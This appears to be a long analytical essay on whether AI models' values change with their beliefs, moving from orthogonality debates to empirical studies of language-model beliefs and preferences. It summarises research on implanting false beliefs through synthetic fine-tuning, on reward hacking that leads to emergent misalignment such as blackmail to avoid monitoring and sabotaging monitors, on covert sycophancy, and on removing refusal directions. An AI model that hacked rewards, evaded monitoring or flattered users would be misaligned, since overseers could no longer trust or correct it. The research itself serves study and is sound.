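Jessica Taylor thinks agents' values generally change as they learn and become more intelligent, but that different agents need not end up with the same values. She rejects both the strong form of orthogonality and its opposite, which she calls diagonality, the claim that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. Her obliqueness thesis is that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that converge and values that stay fixed.

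Her first argument starts from the fact that no real agent has enough computing power to maximise expected utility in a complicated world. Simple agents tend to have inconsistent preferences, and more intelligent ones have a reason to make theirs consistent. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea might start with a coffee and pay a penny to swap it for tea, another to swap the tea for cocoa, and a third to swap the cocoa for coffee. He would then have the drink he started with and three pence less.

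Taylor concludes that intelligence and values are correlated, which counts against the strong form. She thinks it may count against the weak form too, because very inconsistent preferences might limit how intelligent an agent can be. But the drinker can become consistent by dropping any one of his three preferences, and each choice leaves him with a different favourite drink. A machine that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples are both consistent. So this argument shows that intelligence pushes an agent's values towards consistency, but it gives little reason to expect better values.

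Taylor's second argument uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. A growing collection of small programs bets on the statements, a theorem prover settles the bets it can, and the market prices serve as probabilities. Some statements are undecidable, meaning the system's rules can neither prove nor disprove them. Their probabilities can converge to almost any values consistent with the probabilities of the other statements.

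As the method continues, its probabilities change even for undecidable statements, which look like a good model of values because no proof will ever force two reasoners to agree about them. For example, if the method gives 0.7 to an undecidable statement and 0.5 to its negation, at least one probability must change because the two must eventually add up to 1. The method also can't generally identify undecidable statements in advance, so it has no separate set of value-like beliefs that reasoning doesn't affect. If programmers added a symbol for how good each outcome is, the method's estimates of goodness would change in the same way.

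This is a good argument against assuming that every advanced agent's values will be unaffected by its beliefs. It is less effective against the strong form, which requires only that each goal have at least one straightforward design. A programmer who wanted a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to make it uncertain about whether paperclips were good.

Taylor replies that simple designs often fail when given more computing power. A machine that searches through huge numbers of programs may find one that pursues its own goals and takes over. A critic is confident that designers could build in something like an immune system against such programs. Neither side has shown how the most capable agents would work.

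Her third argument is that intelligent agents adopt more realistic ontologies, and that values depend on the ontology in which an agent states them. Wanting paperclips seems natural at about a human level of intelligence, but odd for an agent that describes the world as quantum fields. To find the translation into the new ontology that distorts the old values least, one must choose how to measure distortion. Taylor points out that this choice seems to be a preference, and reason may not settle it. The tie between damage and fear in the fish tank supports her.

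But many changes of ontology do not change an agent's values. Ruthenis gave the example of learning that people are made of atoms. The effect on values probably depends on whether the discarded concept had a role in them.

The fourth argument concerns symmetries. People who think hard about ethics often notice that two things they had treated differently are alike in every way that seems to matter, and then adjust their values. Parfit's man might notice that Tuesdays are just like Wednesdays. Taylor doubts that we can describe this as learning a new fact while keeping the same values, because the man already knew all the facts about Tuesdays.

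She seems right about that, but a symmetry doesn't determine which way to adjust. The man could start caring about Tuesdays or stop caring about Wednesdays. If the angler's brother likes dogs and realizes that they resemble fish, he might become kinder to fish or less kind to dogs.

Taylor roughly guesses that intelligence and values are only three degrees from diagonal, though she says she isn't sure what the number measures, and one reader suggested sixty degrees.

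Wei Dai, who has written about ontological crises in people, replied that alignment is as important as ever if superintelligent machines can end up with different values, only some of them acceptable to us. Taylor disagreed because she thinks we would have less influence over the outcome and could pass on only a translation of our values. She considers it impossible to align a superintelligence with the values people have now, and would rather focus on modest increases in intelligence.

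Dai answered that he couldn't see how anyone could be so confident. Someone might still discover a general method for moving values between ontologies, so he wants people to keep their options open. Taylor warned that attempts to control the distant future have a poor record. Dai's original point still holds, because on Taylor's own view the values an agent ends up with depend partly on the values it starts with. Developers therefore still have a reason to care about those starting values, though the obliqueness thesis doesn't establish how much good they can do.

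### The dispute over selection pressure

In May 2026 a dispute began over *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay by a writer known as lumpenspace. In it, lumpenspace accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality, but denies that we should expect a self-improving machine to keep a trivial goal it happened to acquire in training.

According to lumpenspace, a paperclip maximiser has to preserve its idea of a paperclip through one scientific revolution after another, and to resist changes that would make it more adaptable. Machines that value intelligence for its own sake have to do neither, so lumpenspace expects them to win in the long run. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* makes a similar argument and compares giving a machine an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point.

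Even a small disadvantage could matter over a long enough time. If two machines start with equal resources, and one's grow by 10% a year while the other's grow by 9%, the first will have about 2.5 times as much after a century and more than 9,000 times as much after a millennium. But a sensible paperclip maximiser would put off making paperclips until it had beaten its rivals. Its only handicap would be the resources needed to remember its goal, and nobody has shown that this would slow its growth by anywhere near a percentage point. It might also win early and eliminate all competition. The essay calls this the real crux, and answers that even a machine without rivals would have to keep getting smarter to stay in control.

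Several critics replied that lumpenspace was attacking a claim nobody had made. They said the orthogonality thesis, even in its strong form, is about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch. They granted that competition makes some goals more likely than others, and added that people who worry about alignment have always stressed how hard it is to keep a goal stable as a machine changes.

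The critics are right about Yudkowsky's definitions. The essay's argument counts against the claim that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, but has little bearing on the weak and strong forms. Some people do believe the bolder claim, though. lumpenspace replied with an informal poll in which 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. Sixteen people are too few to show how common the misreading is. The essay also disputes the claim that there is a significant risk of a superintelligence with a worthless goal. One critic openly endorsed that claim, on the grounds that selection may not have enough time to remove it.

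*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes a testable prediction and lists results that would count against it, such as capable models keeping exactly the goals they were trained to have through major changes in their ontology. But even if the prediction came true, it would not support the hope that better beliefs lead to better values. Competition changes the mix of values because some machines lose, and no machine needs to have learned anything about what is good. The winners would value intelligence, which might be no better for people than valuing paperclips.

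### Agents designed to revise their values

A designer who doesn't want to rely on convergence could try to build a machine that changes its values when its beliefs change. Michele Campolo has proposed such a design, called a free agent. It has a map of the situations it can reach, with a number for how desirable each one is. The designer chooses the initial numbers. The agent has a private workspace in which it learns to reason by trial and error, and its conclusions can change the numbers.

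Campolo explains the idea with a robot. Its programmers give it rules for how to act and, for fun, a rule that makes it believe yellow is the most important colour as soon as it sees something yellow. At first this belief has no effect. But the robot also has a monitor that detects conflicts between its actions and its beliefs about what matters, and resolves them by rewriting the rules for action. Eventually the robot chooses yellow shoes instead of red ones. To make it a free agent, the programmers would replace the rule about yellow with reasoning that the robot had learned for itself.

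On the causal reading, beliefs would determine values in this agent. That doesn't refute Hume, because the monitor serves as the missing desire, like the rule that made a BDI agent tell the cook about bad food. Campolo acknowledges that the design may need another assumption or mechanism to connect beliefs about value to action. So a designer can make the third premise of the convergence argument true of a particular machine, whether or not it holds for rational agents in general.

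The monitor works as well for yellow shoes as for kindness, so the agent's values depend on what it concludes. Campolo expects a suitably educated agent to reason about ethics much as people do, and thinks a free agent built 500 years ago would have opposed witch-hunts. But many educated people at the time reasoned about ethics and supported witch-hunts.

Campolo also argues that malicious developers would avoid free agents because they couldn't control what the agents came to value. Well-meaning developers would have the same problem. The proposal is an outline for others to test and includes no code or experiments, so we don't yet know what such an agent would conclude.

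### When accurate beliefs undermine values

A free agent might learn where its values came from and decide to abandon them. Dale and Saad (2024) examine this possibility in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*. They ask us to imagine someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then finds out that a pill gave her the belief. The belief could still be true, but she no longer has a good reason to hold it.

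An evolutionary debunking argument treats values in the same way. Its premises are that natural selection shaped some of our values and that selection favours whatever helps creatures reproduce, whether or not it is right. Some philosophers use such arguments against particular values, such as favouring our own species or wanting revenge. Others think they undermine every moral belief we have. If they are right, this is a difficulty for the convergence argument, because we would have no reliable moral knowledge against which to check a machine's conclusions.

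These arguments are controversial, but a machine could change its values in response to an unsound argument as easily as a sound one. Developers might try to keep the arguments away from it. Dale and Saad doubt this would work, because the premises are scattered throughout any large collection of human writing. A clever machine might also notice the omission and conclude that its developers had something to hide.

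Training a machine to accept every debunking argument would soon ruin its values, and training it to accept only the good ones could still fail in subtler ways. For example, the machine might correctly give up a prejudice against other species because the prejudice comes from tribal instincts, and then give up the special importance of friends and family for the same reason.

Dale and Saad therefore recommend machines that err toward changing their values too little rather than too much. Responding wrongly to a debunking argument could make almost any powerful safe machine dangerous, while responding correctly wouldn't be enough to make a dangerous machine safe. A cautious machine will also be slow to give up mistaken values, but Dale and Saad accept this as long as people can correct the machine later.

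They also suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when a large enough share of them agreed. To test it, developers could give the members fabricated evidence that we believe early death is bad only because of evolution. The members would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly bigger budget, without knowing that the person is hypothetical.

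If a bad argument has a 10% chance of persuading each of three members of the parliament, and their errors are independent, it has a 0.1% chance of persuading all three. But Dale and Saad's simple example uses three copies of one language model with different instructions and further training. If the copies kept the same weaknesses, the chance of persuading all three could be close to 10%. The parliament is also a poor fit for tasks such as driving, where doing nothing can be as dangerous as doing the wrong thing.

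### What a designer can expect

Better information should help a machine pursue whatever it already values. A machine that cares about suffering will be more careful with fish once it learns that they feel pain. The same knowledge will help a machine that wants only paperclips predict which of its plans people will try to stop. A well-informed machine should also understand human values in detail, which would make it easier for us to explain what we want but would not make the machine want the same things.

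A designer also shouldn't assume that good values will stay the same. They could change as a machine learns more and resolves inconsistencies in its preferences, replaces its concepts or comes across a debunking argument. Earlier tests of its values may then no longer apply.

Better beliefs would improve a machine's values only if the machine wanted whatever is good and had a reliable way of finding out what that is. Designers might be able to give it that desire, as Campolo proposes, but nobody has shown how to give it a reliable way of finding out what is good. Without one, the machine would act on its moral conclusions even when they were wrong. For example, the angler who followed Broome's formula went back to the lake after hearing a single argument that the pain of fish probably didn't matter, and would have done so whether the argument was good or bad.

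## Whether language models have beliefs and values that predict what they do

Changing a machine's beliefs can improve its values only if it has both. Researchers can test whether language models do, at least in the functional sense, by checking whether attributing a belief or a value to a model helps predict what it does. There is good evidence that models have beliefs in this sense, and fairly good evidence that those beliefs shape their instrumental values. The evidence that models have stable values is much weaker, partly because what a model seems to value depends on how researchers ask.

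### Tests for machine belief

Interpretationists say that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) take this test from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman and turn it into an experiment. They do not claim that interpretationism is the right theory of belief.

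On this view, what happens inside the system doesn't matter. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. They consider several theories of what makes an internal state represent something, such as that it carries information about the thing or that its structure matches the world's. They argue that language models meet key conditions of each.

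Other philosophers are more sceptical. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) examines the view that models only pass on what people have written, as a library does. It first defends this view, on the grounds that even new text could inherit its meaning from human originals, but then argues that the view has trouble with cases in which a model refers to something new. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye 2025) argues that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, which models can't plausibly have.

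If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model that prints "30%" when asked about rain hasn't literally said anything. The number might still predict whether the model will recommend an umbrella, which is all the functional sense of belief requires.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, a model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the game cases, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged one of the players. In the scientific cases, it read the materials of a social science experiment and judged whether the average result would be higher in one condition than in the other.

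Each case had one unknown with a yes-or-no answer, and the researchers asked the model 16 separate questions about it. In three, they asked how likely a "yes" was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat unlikely". In one, they asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. In the other twelve, they asked for a decision on stated terms. They told the model to act if the probability was above a certain level in four of these, offered it a bet in another four, and told it how much worse it was to miss a real case than to raise a false alarm in the last four.

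The terms matched across these framings. For example, a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise is worth taking when the probability of disease is above 20%. A model that thinks the probability is 15% should accept the bets that gain 19 or 9 points and refuse the ones that gain 4 or 2. It should also screen the patient if told to act above 5% or 10%, but not if told to act above 20% or 33%. If its answers fit this pattern, a single probability can account for all of them.

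A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so Smolin and Wilder treat its degree of belief as a hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, that each answer reflects imperfectly. If $P_j$ is the probability that the model says yes to decision *j*, then:

$$\ln\frac{P_j}{1-P_j}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\ln\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta_j>0$$

$\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ fix the model's threshold, the value of *z* at which it is equally likely to say yes or no. A larger $\beta_j$ makes the switch from no to yes sharper. For example, if the threshold is 0.2 and *z* is 0.3, the model says yes 63% of the time when $\beta_j$ is 1, and 94% of the time when it is 5. When asked for a probability, the model reports numbers that scatter around *z*. The formula also assumes that the 16 answers are independent once we know *z*, so any correlation among them must come from *z*.

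The researchers fitted these settings on some of the cases and tested them on others. In the test cases, they inferred *z* from the three judgements of probability and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the same in reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, or how often a prediction puts two cases in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5, and predictions for the most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95. These predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers (R-squared). Predictions for less capable models scored much lower.

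Adding a second hidden number, or letting the curves take more flexible shapes, didn't detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the answer to one direct question about the probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, so we can usually learn what a strong model believes about this kind of question by asking it.

In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder fitted one formula to two of the three framings, such as stated probabilities and costs, and used it to predict answers in the third. They did the same with the three domains, then changed both the framing and the domain. For the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1 and R-squared was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Predictions for weaker models became considerably less accurate.

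Weaker models also often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision without a bet. They may have been averse to risk, or they may have reported probabilities on a different scale from the one they acted on. The example of Ruth, Tom and their umbrellas raised the same problem. Smolin and Wilder avoid its general form by assuming that a model's reported probabilities average out to *z*, much as we would assume that Ruth is sincere when she tells us how likely rain is.

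### Whose belief it is

A model's beliefs may vary from one conversation to the next even though its weights stay the same. To measure this variation, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain. After each passage, they asked the model for a probability five times. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which passage the model had written.

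A model's answers in one run helped to predict its decisions in another, as we would expect if the runs shared knowledge from training. But answers from the same run generally predicted decisions better, so some of what the model believes about a patient is specific to a single run.

### Who supplied the goals

A medical risk calculator that applied the right threshold to each bet would also give perfectly coherent answers about kidney disease, so a system can pass part of this test with very little that we would call a mind. But the calculator couldn't also play Werewolf. The predictions succeed across domains, which is a good reason to say that strong models have beliefs.

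Strong models may have achieved this coherence by writing out the comparison, since the prompts asked for reasoning before each answer. A model could write down an estimate of 15%, compare it with the stated 20% and decline to act. A belief would still be guiding the decision, but the experiment covers only one-off decisions about a single yes-or-no unknown. We can't assume that a model would be equally coherent over a week's work with many unknowns.

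The bigger limitation for the chain is that the researchers supplied most of the goals. In twelve of the thirteen decisions, they told the model when to act or how to weigh its mistakes. A model that followed these instructions well would look coherent regardless of what it cared about, if anything.

The exception is the plain question of whether to screen the patient, where a model's threshold depends on how it weighs a missed disease against an unnecessary test. That weighting is a value of sorts, but it is probably either instrumental, if the model is trying to protect the patient's health, or borrowed from medical guidelines. The experiment shows beliefs guiding action, but it doesn't test whether a model has terminal values or whether beliefs affect them.

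### Whether preferences fit a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied models' preferences without assigning them goals. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, requiring them to answer "A" or "B". They also swapped the order of the options, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

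They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the choices. Because the choices varied, each outcome *x* had an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$ around it. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ turns the gap between the averages, measured against the noise, into a probability. If the gap is as large as the noise, the model chooses *x* about 84% of the time.

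Larger models' choices fitted a utility function better and contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1%. The researchers could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models. This is the kind of evidence that Goldstein and Levinstein's test requires.

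One result that bears on the link between beliefs and instrumental values is that larger models assigned an uncertain event a value close to its expected utility. For example, their utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election roughly matched the average of their utilities for the possible Democratic winners, weighted by each candidate's probability of winning. The prompt didn't state these probabilities, so the models had to supply them.

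In the other test, the researchers wrote 20 small scenarios in which two starting situations could each lead to a good or a bad ending. If a good ending is worth 1 and a bad one 0, a start with a 70% chance of the good ending should be worth 0.7. Larger models' utilities came closer to this pattern, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. These models seem to value some things for their expected consequences, as people do.

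The paper also claims that these utilities guide what models do. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. They still often named another option, and the test covered only answers to questions, not actions.

The most widely discussed results were exchange rates between lives in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility a model assigned to saving different numbers of people in each country, then used the curves to calculate how many lives in one country the model would trade for one in another. They calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also found that it ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. They called such preferences deeply ingrained biases, which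 the model might deny if asked outright.

### What happens when "no preference" is an option

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries. When it had to state a preference, it again ranked some countries above others. It chose "no preference" for every pair when the scale included a neutral midpoint.

If a model consistently picks the same option when forced to choose, that doesn't necessarily reflect anything it cares about. A shopper who doesn't mind which brand of salt she buys may still always pick up the blue packet. Her choices would fit a utility function perfectly, even though she wouldn't pay any more for the blue one.

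The neutral answers don't settle the matter either, because post-training may have taught GPT-4o to say that all lives are equal whenever it can, while its other choices still favour some people. Because Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of estimating exchange rates, they also didn't explain why forced choices would favour one Japanese life over several American ones.

In other experiments, they gave five models survey questions from around the world and changed only the order of the possible answers, or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In a simulated hiring task, asking a model to explain itself before rating two versions of a cover letter changed some of its apparent preferences considerably. Answers to a questionnaire about a model's worldview could be similarly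 sensitive to how the questions are asked.

Researchers can also measure a model's preferences from its internal scores. Before a model answers "A" or "B", it computes a score for each possible word, and the gap between two scores determines the odds of choosing one word over the other. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) treats this gap as a difference in utility. The gap shows how strongly the model favours an answer, but a habit of answering "A" would also widen it.

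### What models say they value and what they choose

We could judge these methods by how well each predicts what a model does. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared seven models' stated values with their choices between actions. It covered 56 of Schwartz's values in settings that each paired one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as health or religion. For each value in each setting, a model said whether it agreed with the value and, in a separate task, chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it.

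The paper describes the mismatch as substantial, but the two answers conflicted in only 14% to 19% of cases, depending on the model. The models agreed with most values, though, so many answers would match by chance. A model that agreed 75% of the time in both tasks would give matching answers 62.5% of the time even if its answers were otherwise unrelated.

Shen and colleagues therefore also used a score that ignores the cases in which a model accepted the value both times. A perfect match scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.56 and GPT-3.5-turbo only 0.18. In nearly all of GPT-3.5-turbo's conflicts, the model rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it.

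The wording of the actions may explain some of these conflicts. In one example, a model rejected "social power" but chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and keep everyone to a timetable. Many people who dislike dominating others would call that ordinary management. People's intentions also predict their behaviour only moderately, so a gap between the values models state and the actions they choose doesn't by itself make them unlike people.

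*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the match between models' stated values and their choices depends on the answers they are allowed to give. The researchers ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models, first by having the model compare the values directly and then by having it choose what to do in 3,000 dilemmas. When models had to pick a side every time, the match between the two rankings varied widely from model to model. The match improved when models could answer "depends" or "equal preference" about the abstract values and only their decisive answers were counted. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

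When the models could also answer this way in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they made too few decisive choices to give a reliable ranking. The priorities models state firmly seem to carry over to forced choices, but many of their other priorities seem to be weak or depend on the situation. Mahajan and colleagues also put a model's own stated ranking into its system prompt. With all 16 values included, this often made its choices match the ranking less well.

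### Choices that models have to carry out

In all the studies above, a model's choice had no consequences for the model, but in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models begin the task they had chosen. In one experiment, models chose between a task and a version with twice as many items, such as sorting 20 words or 40. When a tedious task and a creative task required the same length of output, models were usually more likely to choose the shorter version of the tedious one, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

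In another experiment, researchers let 20 models write whatever they liked. One of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled 84% of all the resulting essays "contemplative". The researchers then wrote questions that would call for answers like these essays, and had the models choose which of two questions to answer. Nearly every model preferred the new questions to every category of real question from the website Quora. The models' free writing therefore predicted their later choices, as we would expect if it reflected their values.

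The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, an effect equivalent to choosing such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, since the model can avoid displeasing someone by not answering. But the labels for how unwelcome an answer would be came from models, which often disagreed, so some other feature of these questions may explain why the models avoided them.

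As in *Utility Engineering*, more capable models had more coherent preferences, at least for questions. For professional tasks, the evidence for this trend largely disappeared when the researchers excluded models with a strong bias toward the first or the second option listed. Wang and colleagues also found that several preferences, such as the aversion to tedium, had no obvious source in what developers reward. The researchers had no pre-trained versions of the models to compare, so they couldn't tell whether these preferences came from pre-training or post-training.

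The experiment shows that models' choices between tasks follow predictable patterns. Having to do the chosen task makes a choice more consequential only if it matters to the model which task it does, and the experiment can't establish that.

### Values in agents that use tools

An agent working through a long task can express values nobody asked it about. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 394 simulated environments and 4,335 tasks, each with a conflict between two values that the instructions don't mention. The tasks cover 332 values and traits from 28 psychological inventories. For each task, the researchers prepared two reference solutions, one favouring each value, and psychologists checked them. Another language model then scored how closely the agent's steps followed each solution.

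The 14 models tested had similar priorities. On a list of moral values, care or loyalty came first for 11 of the 14. On an inventory of everyday life values, privacy was among the bottom two for all 14. This similarity might reflect shared training data, or the tasks might make some values easier to act on than others.

Dong and colleagues found that the same model could show different priorities when answering multiple-choice questions than when working as an agent on matching items. Their theorem about this difference adds little to the experimental comparison, since it amounts to the claim that values measured in the two settings agree if and only if the behaviour does.

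Priorities also changed with the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, and changed even more when the researchers added written skills designed to steer the agent. A value is supposed to apply across situations, so these changes make it harder to attribute the values to the model alone. But a harness may change what an agent notices or believes about its task, and its behaviour could then change while its values stayed the same.

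These explanations are difficult to separate because an agent's score depends on what it attends to and how it interprets the evidence, as well as on what it does. An agent could therefore get a low score for privacy because it didn't care about exposing someone's medical file, or because it never realised the file was private. To find out which, researchers would have to tell the agent that the file was private and see whether it behaved differently.

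## What happens to a model's values when its beliefs are changed

Telling an agent that a medical file is private changes one of its beliefs for the length of a task. Researchers can also change a model's beliefs by training it further or by altering its internal activity while it answers. They can then compare the changed model's values with those of an unchanged copy, which nobody can do with people.

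### Implanting a fact

Recipes usually say to bake a cake at about 350°F. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to believe that the right temperature is 450°F. Their method, synthetic document fine-tuning, starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false fact is true. A language model generates ideas for documents that such a world would contain, such as textbooks and news articles, then writes and revises them. The researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama to predict the text, much as in pre-training. They included the web pages, and a short tag marking each synthetic document, to make the model less likely to bring up the new fact in unrelated conversations.

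They did this with 24 false facts, one at a time. Some were plausible pieces of news, while others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They then tested how deeply the model believed each one:

- To see whether it applied the belief, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.
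- To see whether it would defend the belief, they told it that it had just been trained on something false and should rely on common sense. They also had a second model argue against the belief over four turns.
- To see how it represented the belief internally, they used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained the probes to separate true statements from false ones, then applied them to the implanted facts.

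Most of the plausible facts passed these tests, and having a model reason for longer before answering made little difference. The absurd ones were fragile. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. When the researchers put a false fact in the system prompt instead of training the model on it, the model used the fact in its work but often gave it up when challenged.

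In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller model and looked for any single pattern of activity that separated them. They found one that distinguished most of the false facts, though not the most plausible ones. They point out that this pattern may reflect either disbelief or quirks of the synthetic documents, which contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

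*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a method that uses less training data. It trains a model on 200 to 500 documents per fact while the fact appears in the system prompt. This worked better than prompting alone, but the model gave up its belief more easily under repeated pushback than models each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

None of this required a change of values. A model that sets the oven to 450°F may have the same goal as before, such as a well-baked cake or a satisfied user, and a new belief about how to achieve it. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they implanted only isolated facts, not beliefs about what is good or bad.

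However, their method would let researchers repeat the angler's story with a machine. They could train one copy of a model on documents reporting that sea cucumbers feel pain, and a second copy on documents reporting that they don't. If the first copy became more reluctant to recommend cooking sea cucumbers alive, we would expect that from a model that already objected to pain. The researchers would then ask both copies about dogs, which the documents never mentioned. If the first copy had also become more protective of dogs, one of its values would have changed. A little-studied animal is a good choice because models adopt plausible beliefs most readily.

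### A belief that failed to guide later learning

A belief can pass all these tests and still not have the effects we would expect. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found this when they studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task, for example by ending a program before its tests run. Models that learn to do this can also start to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as blackmailing someone to avoid being monitored. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. They can largely prevent this misalignment by telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this case.

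Jose and Stastny tested whether an implanted belief could have the same effect as that instruction. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find weaknesses in tests. After this training, the model described hacking favourably, defended this view in debate and approved of its own hacked answers. Jose and Stastny then trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by cheating.

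The implanted belief did not protect the model from misalignment. Models with the belief had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for models that had learned to hack without the documents. Models that had received the instruction scored about as low as models that never learned to hack. The documents had made the model more willing to disrupt a monitoring system even before any training in hacking, but the difference between models with and without the documents remained when Jose and Stastny left that test out.

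If a "belief" is whatever helps predict what a model does, this model's belief helped predict what it would say about hacking but not how hacking would affect it. Jose and Stastny suggest that their documents failed to override a link the model had already learned between hacking and bad conduct, and may even have strengthened it.

Adding a new link was easier. In a second experiment, researchers trained a model on documents that associated reward hacking with particular ethical stances. When the model later learned to hack, it expressed those stances. This resembles Bem's self-perception theory, in that the model had learned what kind of agent hacks and, once it hacked, answered like that kind of agent.

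This is some of the best evidence that changing a model's beliefs can change what it appears to value, and it fits the causal reading. But the documents may have taught the model to produce hacking and the stances together, without a belief about itself connecting them. Even if a belief was involved, the stances might last only as long as the belief did. Researchers could test this by training the model on further documents that retracted the link between hacking and the stances. If the model kept the stances, it would have a value that no longer depended on the belief.

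### Changing what a model says about minds

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) changed models' beliefs without any training in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*. A model's internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers, and researchers can look for a direction in which those numbers differ between two kinds of text. They can then remove that direction or add more of it while the model answers.

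Kim and colleagues used two such directions in three small models. Removing the first largely stops a model from refusing harmful requests. They found the second by comparing texts in which a model affirms that it is conscious with texts in which it denies this. They asked the models how far various things have minds, intentions or emotions, on a scale from 0 to 10, and compared most of the answers with those of 500 Americans:

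| Mind attributed to | Unaltered models | Refusal removed | Consciousness added | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | not asked |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Cars, televisions and other technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Mountains, trees, wind | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | not asked |

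The models' belief in God, ghosts and other supernatural things also rose with each change. Their ability to work out what story characters were thinking did not measurably change.

Kim and colleagues conclude that when safety training discourages models from claiming consciousness, it also suppresses their beliefs about other minds. The unaltered models do seem to underrate animals. But adding the consciousness direction made the models rate almost everything at about 7 and attribute nearly as much mind to technology as to people. Their answers moved closer to the human average for animals but much further from it for the other three categories that people rated. The researchers had found the direction by comparing affirmations with denials, so it may partly reflect a general tendency to say yes.

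The results for one model, Gemma-2-9B, also count against the idea that its belief in its own consciousness caused the other changes. When the researchers removed its refusal direction, its rating of its own consciousness rose only from 0.00 to 0.15, while its ratings for animals rose from 2.92 to 4.12. It did, however, become much more likely to call itself an agent. Kim and colleagues say that the causal role of self-attributed consciousness has yet to be tested.

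They also report that models' values became more human. They base this on 95 questions from the General Social Survey, which asks Americans about their beliefs and attitudes. The models' answers moved closest to the human answers on the questions labelled "Values", but there are only five of these. Four are about sacrificing oneself for a loved one, and the fifth is about accepting a relative's marriage to someone of a different religion.

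The measure of closeness was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which de Blanc also used to compare ontologies. It can fall just because a model becomes less certain. Suppose people split evenly between two answers and a model gives the first answer 99% of the time. The divergence is about 1.61. If the model later gives the first answer only 70% of the time, the divergence falls to about 0.09, although the model's preferred answer is the same.

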